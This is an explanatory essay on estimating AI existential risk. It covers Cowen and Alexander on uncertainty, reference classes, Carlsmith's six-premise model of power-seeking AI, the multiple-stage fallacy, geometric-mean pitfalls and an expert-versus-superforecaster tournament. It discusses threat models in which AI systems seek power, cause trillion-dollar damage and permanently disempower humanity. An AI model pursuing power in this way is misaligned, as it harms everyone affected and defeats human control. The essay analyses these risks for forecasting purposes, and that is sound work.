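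In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people should resist being talked into fear of AI. He calls the technology a truly major advance, but says nobody foresees the eventual effects of radical technologies, just as no one at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of the changes to come. People can predict the short term imperfectly, but beyond that, he writes, "Radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely."

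Cowen adds that someone who reasons about the distant future from a blank slate will become more pessimistic the longer they continue, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to explain how a complicated society will adapt and hold together. He thinks they will also come under an "illusion of predictability", and he is especially suspicious of arguments with many parts and newly invented concepts.

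The strongest version of this argument is that if intelligent people would come up with frightening stories about AI whether or not AI was dangerous, the stories are weak evidence of danger. That would be a good reason to set P(sound) low, and the estimate would then depend mostly on the baseline. Arguments for utopia deserve similar suspicion if their authors enjoy writing them, although Cowen's point that destruction is easier to describe doesn't apply to them.

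Suppose an argument would make catastrophe 99% likely if sound, and the probability is otherwise 0.1%. Someone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being sound would put the probability of catastrophe at about 50%. If they give it a 10% chance, their estimate would still be about 10%. To reach an estimate of 1%, they have to be about 99% sure that the argument is unsound. That may be the right view of a long speculative argument, but it is a confident judgment about that argument, and general uncertainty about the future does not support it.

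Cowen gives reasons besides uncertainty for going ahead with AI. Asked whether he would board a plane that might not land safely, he replies that staying on the ground is not an option. In his view, the long period of stability that most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so people may as well get something in return for the upheaval. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. But he expects the good from technological change to outweigh the bad considerably. If nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, neither can he, so his optimism needs a separate defence.

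### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had moved from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". That summary leaves out Cowen's claim that stability is ending anyway, but it identifies a gap in his argument. Cowen calls extinction only a "distant possibility" and never explains why. Alexander, whose own estimate was 33%, wondered whether "distant" meant 33%, 5–10% or 1%. He then tried three ways of filling the gap.

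Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill all of humanity, and that without strong evidence people should keep their estimates close to that low rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. No such visit has ever happened, so there is no past rate to use. Nobody would know what was going to happen, but few people would conclude that the ship was nothing to worry about.

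The number of futures someone can list doesn't determine how likely extinction is. If extinction were 1% likely because it was one of a hundred possibilities, doubling the list would halve its probability. In the starship example, the list could include aliens who are scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or who died long ago. These scenarios also differ in how specific they are. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion requires them to hand out a particular food at fixed intervals.

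Cowen's statement that all specific scenarios are unlikely faces the same difficulty. "Humanity survives" and "humanity does not survive" can't both be unlikely, and an outcome can be likely even when every particular route to it is unlikely, as with Stockfish's win.

The last possibility is a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls early reactions to the coronavirus, when doctors found no studies of whether it could spread between people and reassured the public that there was "no evidence" that it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called such disputes "null hypothesis football": one side assumes no risk until someone demonstrates it, while the other assumes a risk until someone demonstrates safety.

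In the abstract of *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), the philosopher John Norton describes the mistake more generally, distinguishing evidence that fails to support a hypothesis from evidence that supports its opposite. The lack of any study of the virus was the first kind, but the public took it as the second. Norton blames probability theory for encouraging the confusion. On the ordinary scale, a low probability for a claim means a high probability for its denial, so a person with no evidence about either cannot give both a low number.

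### Which past cases to count

A listener can use history to justify a low baseline. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that estimates should start from the base rate of human extinction, which it puts at zero, though it concedes that the past is only a limited guide. That zero has to be read as a very low number, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero.

The historical record is also weaker evidence than it looks. Any species that can examine its own history has survived so far, so it will find no past extinctions of itself, which is the point Tegmark and Bostrom made about collisions. And an unbroken record is compatible with a fair amount of risk. Alexander supposes there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone. If each had carried a 1% chance of doing so, there would still have been about a 37% chance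 of surviving all hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

He offers an alternative to inventions as the reference class. He suggests that a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. The base rate is near 0% for inventions and near 100% for successor species. He concludes that people should stop playing "reference class tennis", because choosing between the classes requires the same arguments about AI that the base rate was meant to replace.

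Neither successor species nor past inventions settle the matter as a reference class for AI, but we can compare how well each fits. Successor species fit poorly in some respects. Earlier humans did not design their successors, could not test them, and in some cases may have evolved into them rather than been killed by them. Inventions fit poorly in the respect that worries people most, because past inventions such as the printing press could not make plans. Someone who expects AI to consist of limited services, as Drexler suggested, has reason to give more weight to inventions, while someone who expects agents with their own goals has reason to give more weight to successor species.

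In *X-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell divides his belief among several ways of estimating the risk because he is unsure whether to rely on humanity's survival so far, the fate of earlier human species, the experts or the arguments themselves. Giving 3% weight to a model in which catastrophe is nearly certain, and the rest to models in which it hardly ever happens, produces an overall estimate of about 3%. Chappell thinks anything from roughly 0.1% to 5% is a reasonable estimate of the risk that a catastrophe from any cause will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects this century. He leans towards 1%, though he concedes that these are "basically made-up numbers".

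Spreading belief this way has the advantage that no single objection can reduce the result to zero. To get a baseline below 0.1%, the listener would have to be more than 99.9% sure that every alarming model was irrelevant. But the method doesn't supply the weights, and a person who gave the successor species a weight of 30% would be following it as faithfully as Chappell does.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

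Alexander argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should start from 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure must have a further reason for it. He uses this rule to demand Cowen's reasons, but doesn't claim that it justifies his own 33%.

The rule of giving 50% to any claim one is totally uncertain about fails with more than two possibilities. Suppose the future holds extinction, utopia or neither, and a listener has no idea which. Under the rule, the listener would give each of the three 50%, for a total of 150%. But the probabilities must add up to 100%, because exactly one of the three will happen.

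Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, made the same objection with a book whose colour nobody knows. If the chance that it is red is one half, so are the chances that it is black and that it is blue, which leaves "three exclusive alternatives all as likely as not". He also discussed an earlier version of the bloxors example, in which the economist William Stanley Jevons gave a probability of one half to the statement that "a Platythliptic Coefficient is positive". Keynes asked whether Jevons would give the same probability to the statement that the coefficient was a perfect cube, and suspected that what Jevons already knew about the word "positive" had influenced his choice of example.

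Giving each of the three futures a probability of one third removes the contradiction, but the result still depends on how the futures are divided. Someone could just as reasonably split "neither" into a somewhat better world, a somewhat worse one and one much like today's. With five possibilities, the chance of extinction would fall from a third to a fifth, although nobody had learned anything. Alexander found the same fault in the list of starship stories.

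The possibilities can't always be divided up in a single correct way. When two coins are tossed, heads-tails and tails-heads count separately, which makes exactly one head twice as likely as two. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, explains that this works because people know the coins are tossed fairly and independently. If people know only that two coins are on display, the same division may not apply, because a collector may have arranged them to show both sides. Many questions also have no finest division. Colours form a continuous range, which someone could divide equally by wavelength or by frequency, with contradictory results.

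Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. A person who knows nothing should treat every uncertain outcome alike, including combinations of outcomes, so "extinction or utopia" would get the same degree of support as "extinction" alone. Probabilities can't do this when both outcomes have some chance of happening. This gives some support to people who refuse to put a number on AI risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but not to those who decline to state a number and still treat the risk as negligible.

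Alexander's demand for reasons is still fair without his 50% rule, because if ignorance does not determine any number, it does not determine a low one. But people who worry about AI also cannot treat 50% as the neutral starting point and leave it to others to argue for a lower number.

### When being wrong makes things worse

*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) describes two kinds of situation in which people might make a mistake. Modern aviation is "default-success" because engineers have decades of experience, crews use checklists, and a crash usually takes several independent failures at once. A new computer program is "default-failure". It usually crashes the first time its author runs it, and fixing one bug often uncovers another that would have crashed it on its own. Langosco also counts first attempts at a new technology and systems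 that a competent adversary is trying to break as default-failure.

In the post, Langosco imagines a conversation about p(doom), defined as the probability that AGI takes over, causes human extinction, or both. Alice gives a high figure because developers seem on course to build an AGI that they don't know how to control. Bob replies that people are bad at predicting new technologies, so her figure should be much lower. Langosco has heard this reply to an estimate of about 10%, from someone who thought 0.5% was right, and to an estimate of 90%, from someone who preferred 10%. Bob's general point doesn't determine which of these lower figures is correct. Langosco thinks that Alice and Bob may be equally uncertain, and that their real disagreement is over whether AGI is more like aviation or more like a new program.

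If AI is like a new program, being wrong about it is not reassuring. A head of security who believes the company's software is full of security holes would not relax on hearing that nobody fully understands that software. In the formula, P(claim | argument unsound) may be high because the mistake itself is dangerous, so the baseline can be the wrong value for that term.

Langosco accepts that someone whose model gives 0.99 should usually come down, and sketches how. The author of the estimate imagines many ways for AGI to develop and finds that nearly all end in extinction. The model is "almost certainly wrong", but most surprises would make things worse. Some would help: regulation might delay AGI by ten years, researchers might learn to understand what happens inside AI systems, or governments might take the danger more seriously than expected. No single one of these is likely to be enough,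 but together they might add up to a 10% chance of survival, which brings the estimate down to 0.90. (Langosco presents these as plausible numbers, not as a personal estimate.)

The formula shows how much this reasoning depends on the second term. If the model has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, then 0.90 requires a probability of catastrophe of about 0.89 even when it is wrong:

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.90

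So most of the 0.90 comes from the belief that AGI is dangerous by default, and very little from the detailed model.

Commenters on the post attacked this belief. One objected that treating failure as the default depends on a model, specifically the standard one in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random goal, and sceptics dispute that model. Another compared AGI to a huge bomb made of a hypothetical chemical. Sceptics doubt that anyone can manufacture the chemical, or that it would react if they did, rather than hoping that the bomb will be easy to defuse. A third argued that surprises can be welcome, pointing out that nobody five years earlier would have taken seriously the idea of building AGI from text predictors that reason in English, which might turn out to be unusually easy to inspect.

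Langosco replied that the post was not meant to convince a sceptic that the risk is high, and that failure looks like the default outcome for AGI only if one accepts further arguments about it. Given this, the post shows that Bob's reply is incomplete, but Alice's estimate is unsupported until she gives those arguments.

The most useful advice in the post is to be uncertain about particular parts of a model instead of everything. Uncertainty about what the first superhuman AI researcher will be able to do makes Langosco more pessimistic, because a safety plan that relies on specific assumptions about it will probably fail. Uncertainty about whether governments will restrict AI has the opposite effect, because the alternative was being certain that they would do nothing.

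A listener can do this with the earlier invented figures, where the argument makes catastrophe 99% likely and has a 0.2 chance of being unsound. Suppose that half of that 0.2 consists of cases in which AI turns out much weaker than expected, where catastrophe has a probability of 0.02. In the other half, AI is as powerful as expected but researchers have misunderstood how to control it, and the probability is 0.5. The total is

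0.99 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.844

This lies between the earlier results of 0.794 and 0.892. For someone who fears AI, doubt about its capability is much more reassuring than doubt about whether anyone understands how to control it.

The claim that AI will end most disease within a decade should face the same test. Doctors have never achieved anything like it, so the baseline is low, and most possible surprises, such as slow trials or side effects, would cause delay. If the argument for the claim has a 50% chance of being sound, and success is 90% likely if it is sound and 2% likely otherwise, the estimate is 46%. People would also be trying to cure nearly everything for the first time, so anyone persuaded that first attempts to control AI will fail by default should consider that argument here too.

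### Counting doubt twice

Langosco also warns that people who give high estimates have usually allowed for model uncertainty already. If Alice has lowered her estimate from 0.99 to 0.90 because her model may be wrong, and Bob then lowers it further for the same reason, he has counted that doubt twice.

The error grows quickly each time the discount is repeated. With a 0.2 chance of a mistake and a baseline of 0.01, an estimate of 0.99 falls to 0.79. Applying the same discount again gives 0.64, and a third time gives 0.51. Almost half the original probability has gone, though nobody has found a new flaw in the argument. The same error affects a confident denial, except that each repetition raises the estimate.

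The listener can avoid this by asking whether a figure is what the speaker's model predicts or what the speaker believes after allowing for errors in the model. An estimate that already allows for those errors may still deserve a discount for a different reason. The listener might know of an objection the speaker has missed, or have evidence that the speaker is overconfident, as Brier's rain forecasters were.

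Bob could have helped Alice by naming something her estimate left out, such as a reason to expect countries to agree on a long delay. She could then have changed that part of her model and seen how much the estimate moved.

### What uncertainty does to dates

Some claims about AI are mainly about timing, and people often assume that uncertainty about timing means "not soon". Alexander writes that people applied the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy to this question for years, and that AI has moved faster since 2017 than most of them expected. He notes that when someone has no idea when a thing will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'."

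Suppose, for example, that a listener in 2026 thinks there is an even chance that some kind of advanced AI will arrive by 2050, a median wait of 24 years. A log-normal distribution is a convenient way to describe the spread around that median, because half the median wait and twice the median wait are equally far from the middle, and no date falls in the past. A number called sigma sets the distribution's width. With a sigma of 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait will be within a factor of 1.6 of the median. With a sigma of 1.0 the factor is 2.7, and with 1.5 it is 4.5.

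| Sigma | Middle 80% of dates | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2038 to 2071 | 0.02% | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1.0 | 2032 to 2112 | 3.7% | 50% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 2029 to 2190 | 11.6% | 50% | 77% |

The figures for 2030 start with the natural logarithm of 4/24, which is −1.79, because 2030 is four years away and the median wait is 24 years. Dividing by sigma shows how many standard deviations 2030 is below the middle of a bell curve. The distance is 3.6 for the narrowest spread, 1.8 for the next and 1.2 for the widest. The event almost never happens by 2030 with the narrowest spread, but it happens more than a tenth of the time with the widest.

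Greater uncertainty therefore makes arrival by 2030 several hundred times more likely, and also makes it more likely that the AI will still not exist in 2100. The average date moves from 2053 to 2100 as the spread widens, because a few very long waits pull it up. Someone who hears only about the later average could wrongly conclude that arrival in the next four years has become less likely.

Someone who has little idea when advanced AI will arrive can't be nearly sure that it won't arrive by 2030, unless they have a separate reason, such as a physical limit on how fast anyone can build the necessary hardware. They can't be nearly sure that it will arrive this century either. This kind of uncertainty therefore raises very low estimates of the chance that advanced AI arrives early and lowers very high estimates of the chance that it arrives eventually.

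The table keeps the median at 2050 and assumes that the AI will arrive eventually. If the listener thinks there is a 20% chance that it never will, every figure shrinks by a fifth, and the 11.6% becomes 9.3%. The median can also depend on how a person describes their ignorance. Suppose they know only that the wait will be between 10 and 30 years. If they treat every length of wait as equally likely, there is an even chance of arrival within 20 years. They could instead treat every speed of progress as equally likely, from a thirtieth of the work remaining today each year to a tenth. The middle speed is then a fifteenth a year, which gives an even chance of arrival within 15 years. Keynes used the same arithmetic for a substance described either by its volume per unit of mass or by its density. To choose between 15 years and 20, the listener needs some evidence about how AI progress works.

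## Judging arguments that have many steps

A listener can find every step of an argument likely and still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. Suppose an argument has five steps that all have to hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The conclusion then has a 59% chance of being true, or 33% if the chance for each step is 80%. Many people who are sceptical of AI risk distrust long chains of theory, and this arithmetic supports that distrust. But the same arithmetic can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen.

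### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion, and they make and carry out plans that accurately account for what power over people would make possible.

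| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
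| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the incentives premise at 80% rather than higher because collections of specialised systems, much like Drexler's services, might do most tasks. His 40% for the alignment premise allows for the chance that training will remove most tendencies to seek power, and that tests will expose many of the systems that still have them. He also sees a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the loss of all human power. After a trillion-dollar disaster, governments and companies might finally act.

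He rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but fairly modest changes would be enough. Raising the alignment premise to 60% and the loss of human power to 55% would give 10.6%.

A product of six uncertain numbers is unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also tried to allow for his suspicion that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, so a reader who lowers his 5% estimate for that reason alone would be counting the same doubt twice.

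### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky recommends against estimating a probability by multiplying together the probabilities of many stages. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of them. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win.

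Yudkowsky describes three mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of many steps. They tend to choose middling probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence, so anyone can lower the overall probability by adding steps (ten steps at 80% each give 11%). They also forget to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, or they remember to but don't change their minds enough. And they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, so they treat some steps as necessary when they aren't.

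Even a careful person can find it hard to imagine the earlier steps having happened. Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and at least one reader thought he had not made the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list. Another reader noticed a subtler problem. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, in which case someone would also be more likely to find a way to revive people.

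Readers also objected to the name, because it suggests that splitting a question into steps is a mistake. One reader, who had taken part in a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the best forecasters split questions this way all the time. Some predictions do require many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

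Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, applied Yudkowsky's criticism to Carlsmith's report. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so a six-step argument comes out near 1.6% and a three-step argument near 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the form of the argument. Soares's own estimate fell from 77% with three steps to 69% with six, even though he was on guard against the effect. Carlsmith's three-step version gives 4.6%, almost the same as his six-step one. That is weak evidence that the length made no difference, because he had already worked with the six steps and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

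Two surveys give some idea of how large the effect is. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject about each step of an adapted version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying their combined answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, while asking them directly gave 23.2%. In Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, superforecasters gave the original argument 1% overall, while multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives about 0.2%. Multiplying produced the lower figure in both surveys, as Yudkowsky would expect. However, the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products even if nobody has made a mistake, so the superforecasters' fivefold difference may overstate the problem.

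### Steps that share a cause

Steps often become likelier together because they have a common cause. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, with a 90% chance of getting through any stage, and an 80% chance that he was an ordinary one, with a 40% chance. Seen from the start, each stage still has a 50% chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), as in Silver's forecast. But the chance of getting through all six is

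0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11

This is about seven times what Silver's multiplication gave. Each success is evidence that the candidate is strong, so the numbers to multiply are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. After four successes, the chance of getting through the last two is 72%. That is close to the market's 74% partly by luck, since the numbers are invented, but a forecaster who kept using 50% would have ignored the evidence from the four successes.

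Carlsmith's premises may share causes in the same way. Soares doubts that an AI that can kill everyone needs to be much more capable than one that can do a trillion dollars of damage. If he is right, humanity's loss of power should be very likely once damage on that scale has happened. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view and had been thinking about revising his 40% estimate for that step. Raising it to 80% would double the total probability to 10.3%.

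Anyone who wants to raise Carlsmith's figures because the steps are correlated has to argue that he allowed too little for the correlation, since each figure already assumes that the earlier premises hold. Some of his steps also have no obvious common cause. As he told Soares, how soon people can build APS systems seems to have little to do with how hard alignment is. Where there is a common cause, he recommends making it a separate premise. For example, a forecaster could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then considered his chances if he was and if he wasn't.

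### Other routes to the same end

Carlsmith's product covers only futures in which all six premises are true, so it is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release a dangerous system by accident. By his figures, the incentives premise fails in 13% of futures (0.65 × 0.2), and the alignment premise fails in another 31% (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.6). A 5% chance of catastrophe in those futures would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.3%.

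Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total would double only if the chance of catastrophe in those futures were about 12%, and he does not think they account for anywhere near half of the risk.

Alternative routes matter more when the claim is broader. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe how people might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they had lost their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. This could happen without a trillion-dollar disaster. This scenario doesn't count against Carlsmith's 5%, which covers only AI systems that seek power, but it is relevant to whether AI will permanently ruin humanity's prospects by any route.

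Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that routes can share weaknesses, so a listener should be careful about adding up their probabilities. If two routes each have a 5% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.75%. It is lower if both tend to occur in the same futures, such as those where governments are too weak to regulate AI at all.

### Good outcomes have many steps too

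Carlsmith also wrote his argument in a positive form, in which humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the six premises fails. That gives about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objected that this was the same calculation reversed, and that it favours survival as strongly as the original form. If each premise had a 50% chance of failing, humanity would have a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

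Soares also proposed writing survival as a chain. In his version, humanity is alive in 2070 only if people have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are good at it. Someone trying to sound modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%, though Soares did not present these as his own numbers. Carlsmith replied that humanity could survive without all three, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years. Both chains leave out some routes to the outcome they describe, so neither product can serve as the final answer.

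Amodei's prediction that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will probably be relics within a decade can be taken apart in the same way. The word "and" already makes it four predictions. If each disease has an 80% chance of becoming curable in time, the chance for all four is 41% if they are independent, and as high as 80% if the same discoveries would cure them all. Suppose a listener settles on 50%, assuming that powerful AI arrives soon enough, which they think is 60% likely. They then give a 40% chance that trials and regulators keep up, and a 50% chance that the treatments reach nearly every patient:

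0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

Before accepting 6%, the listener should look for the mistakes Yudkowsky described. An AI that had found treatments for all four diseases within a few years might also have found ways to shorten trials. If so, the 40% is too low. Raising it to 60%, and raising the chance of reaching patients from 50% to 60%, brings the total to 10.8%.

Other routes add little here. Ordinary research might produce the cures without powerful AI, but hardly within ten years.

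### Why most results can lie below the average

So far each step has had a single probability, although the person who supplied it may have been very unsure. Bates, who has a background in health economics, argues that this uncertainty matters. He borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no sign of aliens. A computer picks one of the survey's answers at random for each step, then multiplies the answers together. Bates ran this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His headline figure was 1.6%.

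The results bunch at the low end because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

Suppose an argument has six independent steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. This gives 64 equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Product | Combinations out of 64 | Share of the average |
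|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 6 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.66% | 15 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 20 | 1.5% |
| 2 or fewer | below 0.01% | 22 | 0.1% |

The average product is 1.56%, but the median is 0.07%. The product is below the average in 57 of the 64 combinations. The other seven account for 89% of the average, and the one in which every step is 0.9 accounts for more than half of the average by itself.

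For a single bet, the average is the right figure to use. A ticket that pays $100 if all six steps hold is worth $1.56, because its chance of paying out, averaged over every weighted combination, is 1.56%. (The formula for doubting an argument adds up cases in the same way.) Someone who sold such tickets at the median price of 7 cents would lose about $1.49 per ticket on average. The average would also be 1.56% if every step were known to have a probability of exactly 0.5. Uncertainty about the probabilities of independent steps therefore spreads out the possible results without making the conclusion less likely.

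This was the critics' main objection to Bates's 1.6%, which is a geometric mean. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so the geometric mean of 1% and 100% is 10%, while the ordinary average is 50.5%. Bates used odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) instead of probabilities, then converted the result back to a probability. Very low values still pull the answer down a long way.

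Suppose a gambler's chance of winning on a machine is either 1% or 49%, and both are equally likely. The chance of winning the next game is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, a gambler who uses 25% expects to gain $5 a game and plays, while one who uses 9% expects to lose $11 and turns down a good bet.

Bates's results show the same problem. If 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%. One critic put the ordinary average of all the simulations at 9.65%.

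Geometric means are arguably suitable when several people forecast the same event, and Bates was working with people's opinions. But most of his simulated results combine one person's view of alignment with another person's view of whether people could contain a dangerous system, so they are forecasts that nobody made. Someone who is pessimistic about one may well be pessimistic about the other. Bates concedes that his method breaks down when steps are correlated, and the effect can be large. If the six steps in the example were always all 0.1 or all 0.9, the average would be 26.6% instead of 1.56%.

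Bates replied to his critics that the spread of results mattered more to him than any single figure, and he has a point here. The median shows which way the estimate will probably move. In the example, someone who discovered the true probability of every step would end up below 1.56% about nine times in ten, and at 53% one time in 64. A fall in the estimate would therefore not show that 1.56% had been too high.

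The spread can also show what is worth finding out. Bates suggests that in a low-risk world governments could treat AI much as they treat natural pandemics, while in a high-risk world they might give up much of its economic benefit to stay safe. A plan designed for the average risk could suit neither world. Using the spread this way works best if the probabilities reflect facts that research can uncover, such as how hard alignment is. Some of the probabilities may instead depend on people's choices, such as how carefully companies test their systems.

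### A checklist for a chain of premises

In a recent review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power through misaligned AI at 2.6%. He multiplied the probabilities of five steps: people build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training fails to align them (30%), better methods fail too (30%), nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40%), and the systems are able to overpower humanity (80%). He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had made each step conditional on the others. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had committed the fallacy anyway.

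- Are the steps conditional? If ordinary training had failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, and better methods would look less promising too. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 60% doubles the total to 5.2%.
- Are there other routes? Bentham's Bulldog gave a separate 8% to people misusing AI, three times his figure for misalignment. Anyone who quotes the 2.6% as his chance that AI ends in disaster leaves out most of the danger he sees.
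- Did someone cut the chain to suit the answer? Harms shows how to do this in the opposite direction, by splitting survival into a hundred separate years. A 99% chance of surviving each year sounds cautious, but it implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. The listener can merge some steps, or write a chain for the opposite outcome, and see whether the two probabilities still add up to 100%.

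## Comparing how experts and superforecasters judge the same claims

Someone who has worked through an argument alone can check their conclusion against the estimates of other people who know the subject. This check is less helpful for AI risk, because well-informed people give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to measure this disagreement and, if possible, reduce it.

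### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 169 people, about half of them experts and half superforecasters (published counts of the two groups differ slightly). The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The superforecasters had earned that name by accurately predicting things like foreign election results and gold prices, usually no more than a year or two ahead.

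Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and after that a mixed team. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words. All of them estimated the chances of extinction and of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

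Before this tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had pointed out that slow feedback makes existential risk a poor fit for an ordinary forecasting tournament. The organisers set money aside to pay for accuracy on the short-run questions in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded persuasion, giving cash prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. But nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* discusses whether this tempted forecasters to give low figures.

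The organisers therefore asked for each long-run forecast in two ways. Participants gave their own belief, with no reward, and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers could score these predictions. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, Karger and colleagues found that people rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and both groups were more accurate than people with no reward. But that experiment used short-run questions, and if a whole group is wrong about 2100, this method rewards people for predicting its mistake. The estimates below are participants' own, unrewarded beliefs.

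### What each group believed

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about the same |

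The experts on each human-caused danger are specialists in it. They were gloomier than the superforecasters about these dangers but not about asteroids, which suggests that they aren't simply gloomier people. The two groups agreed only where there was a long record to work from.

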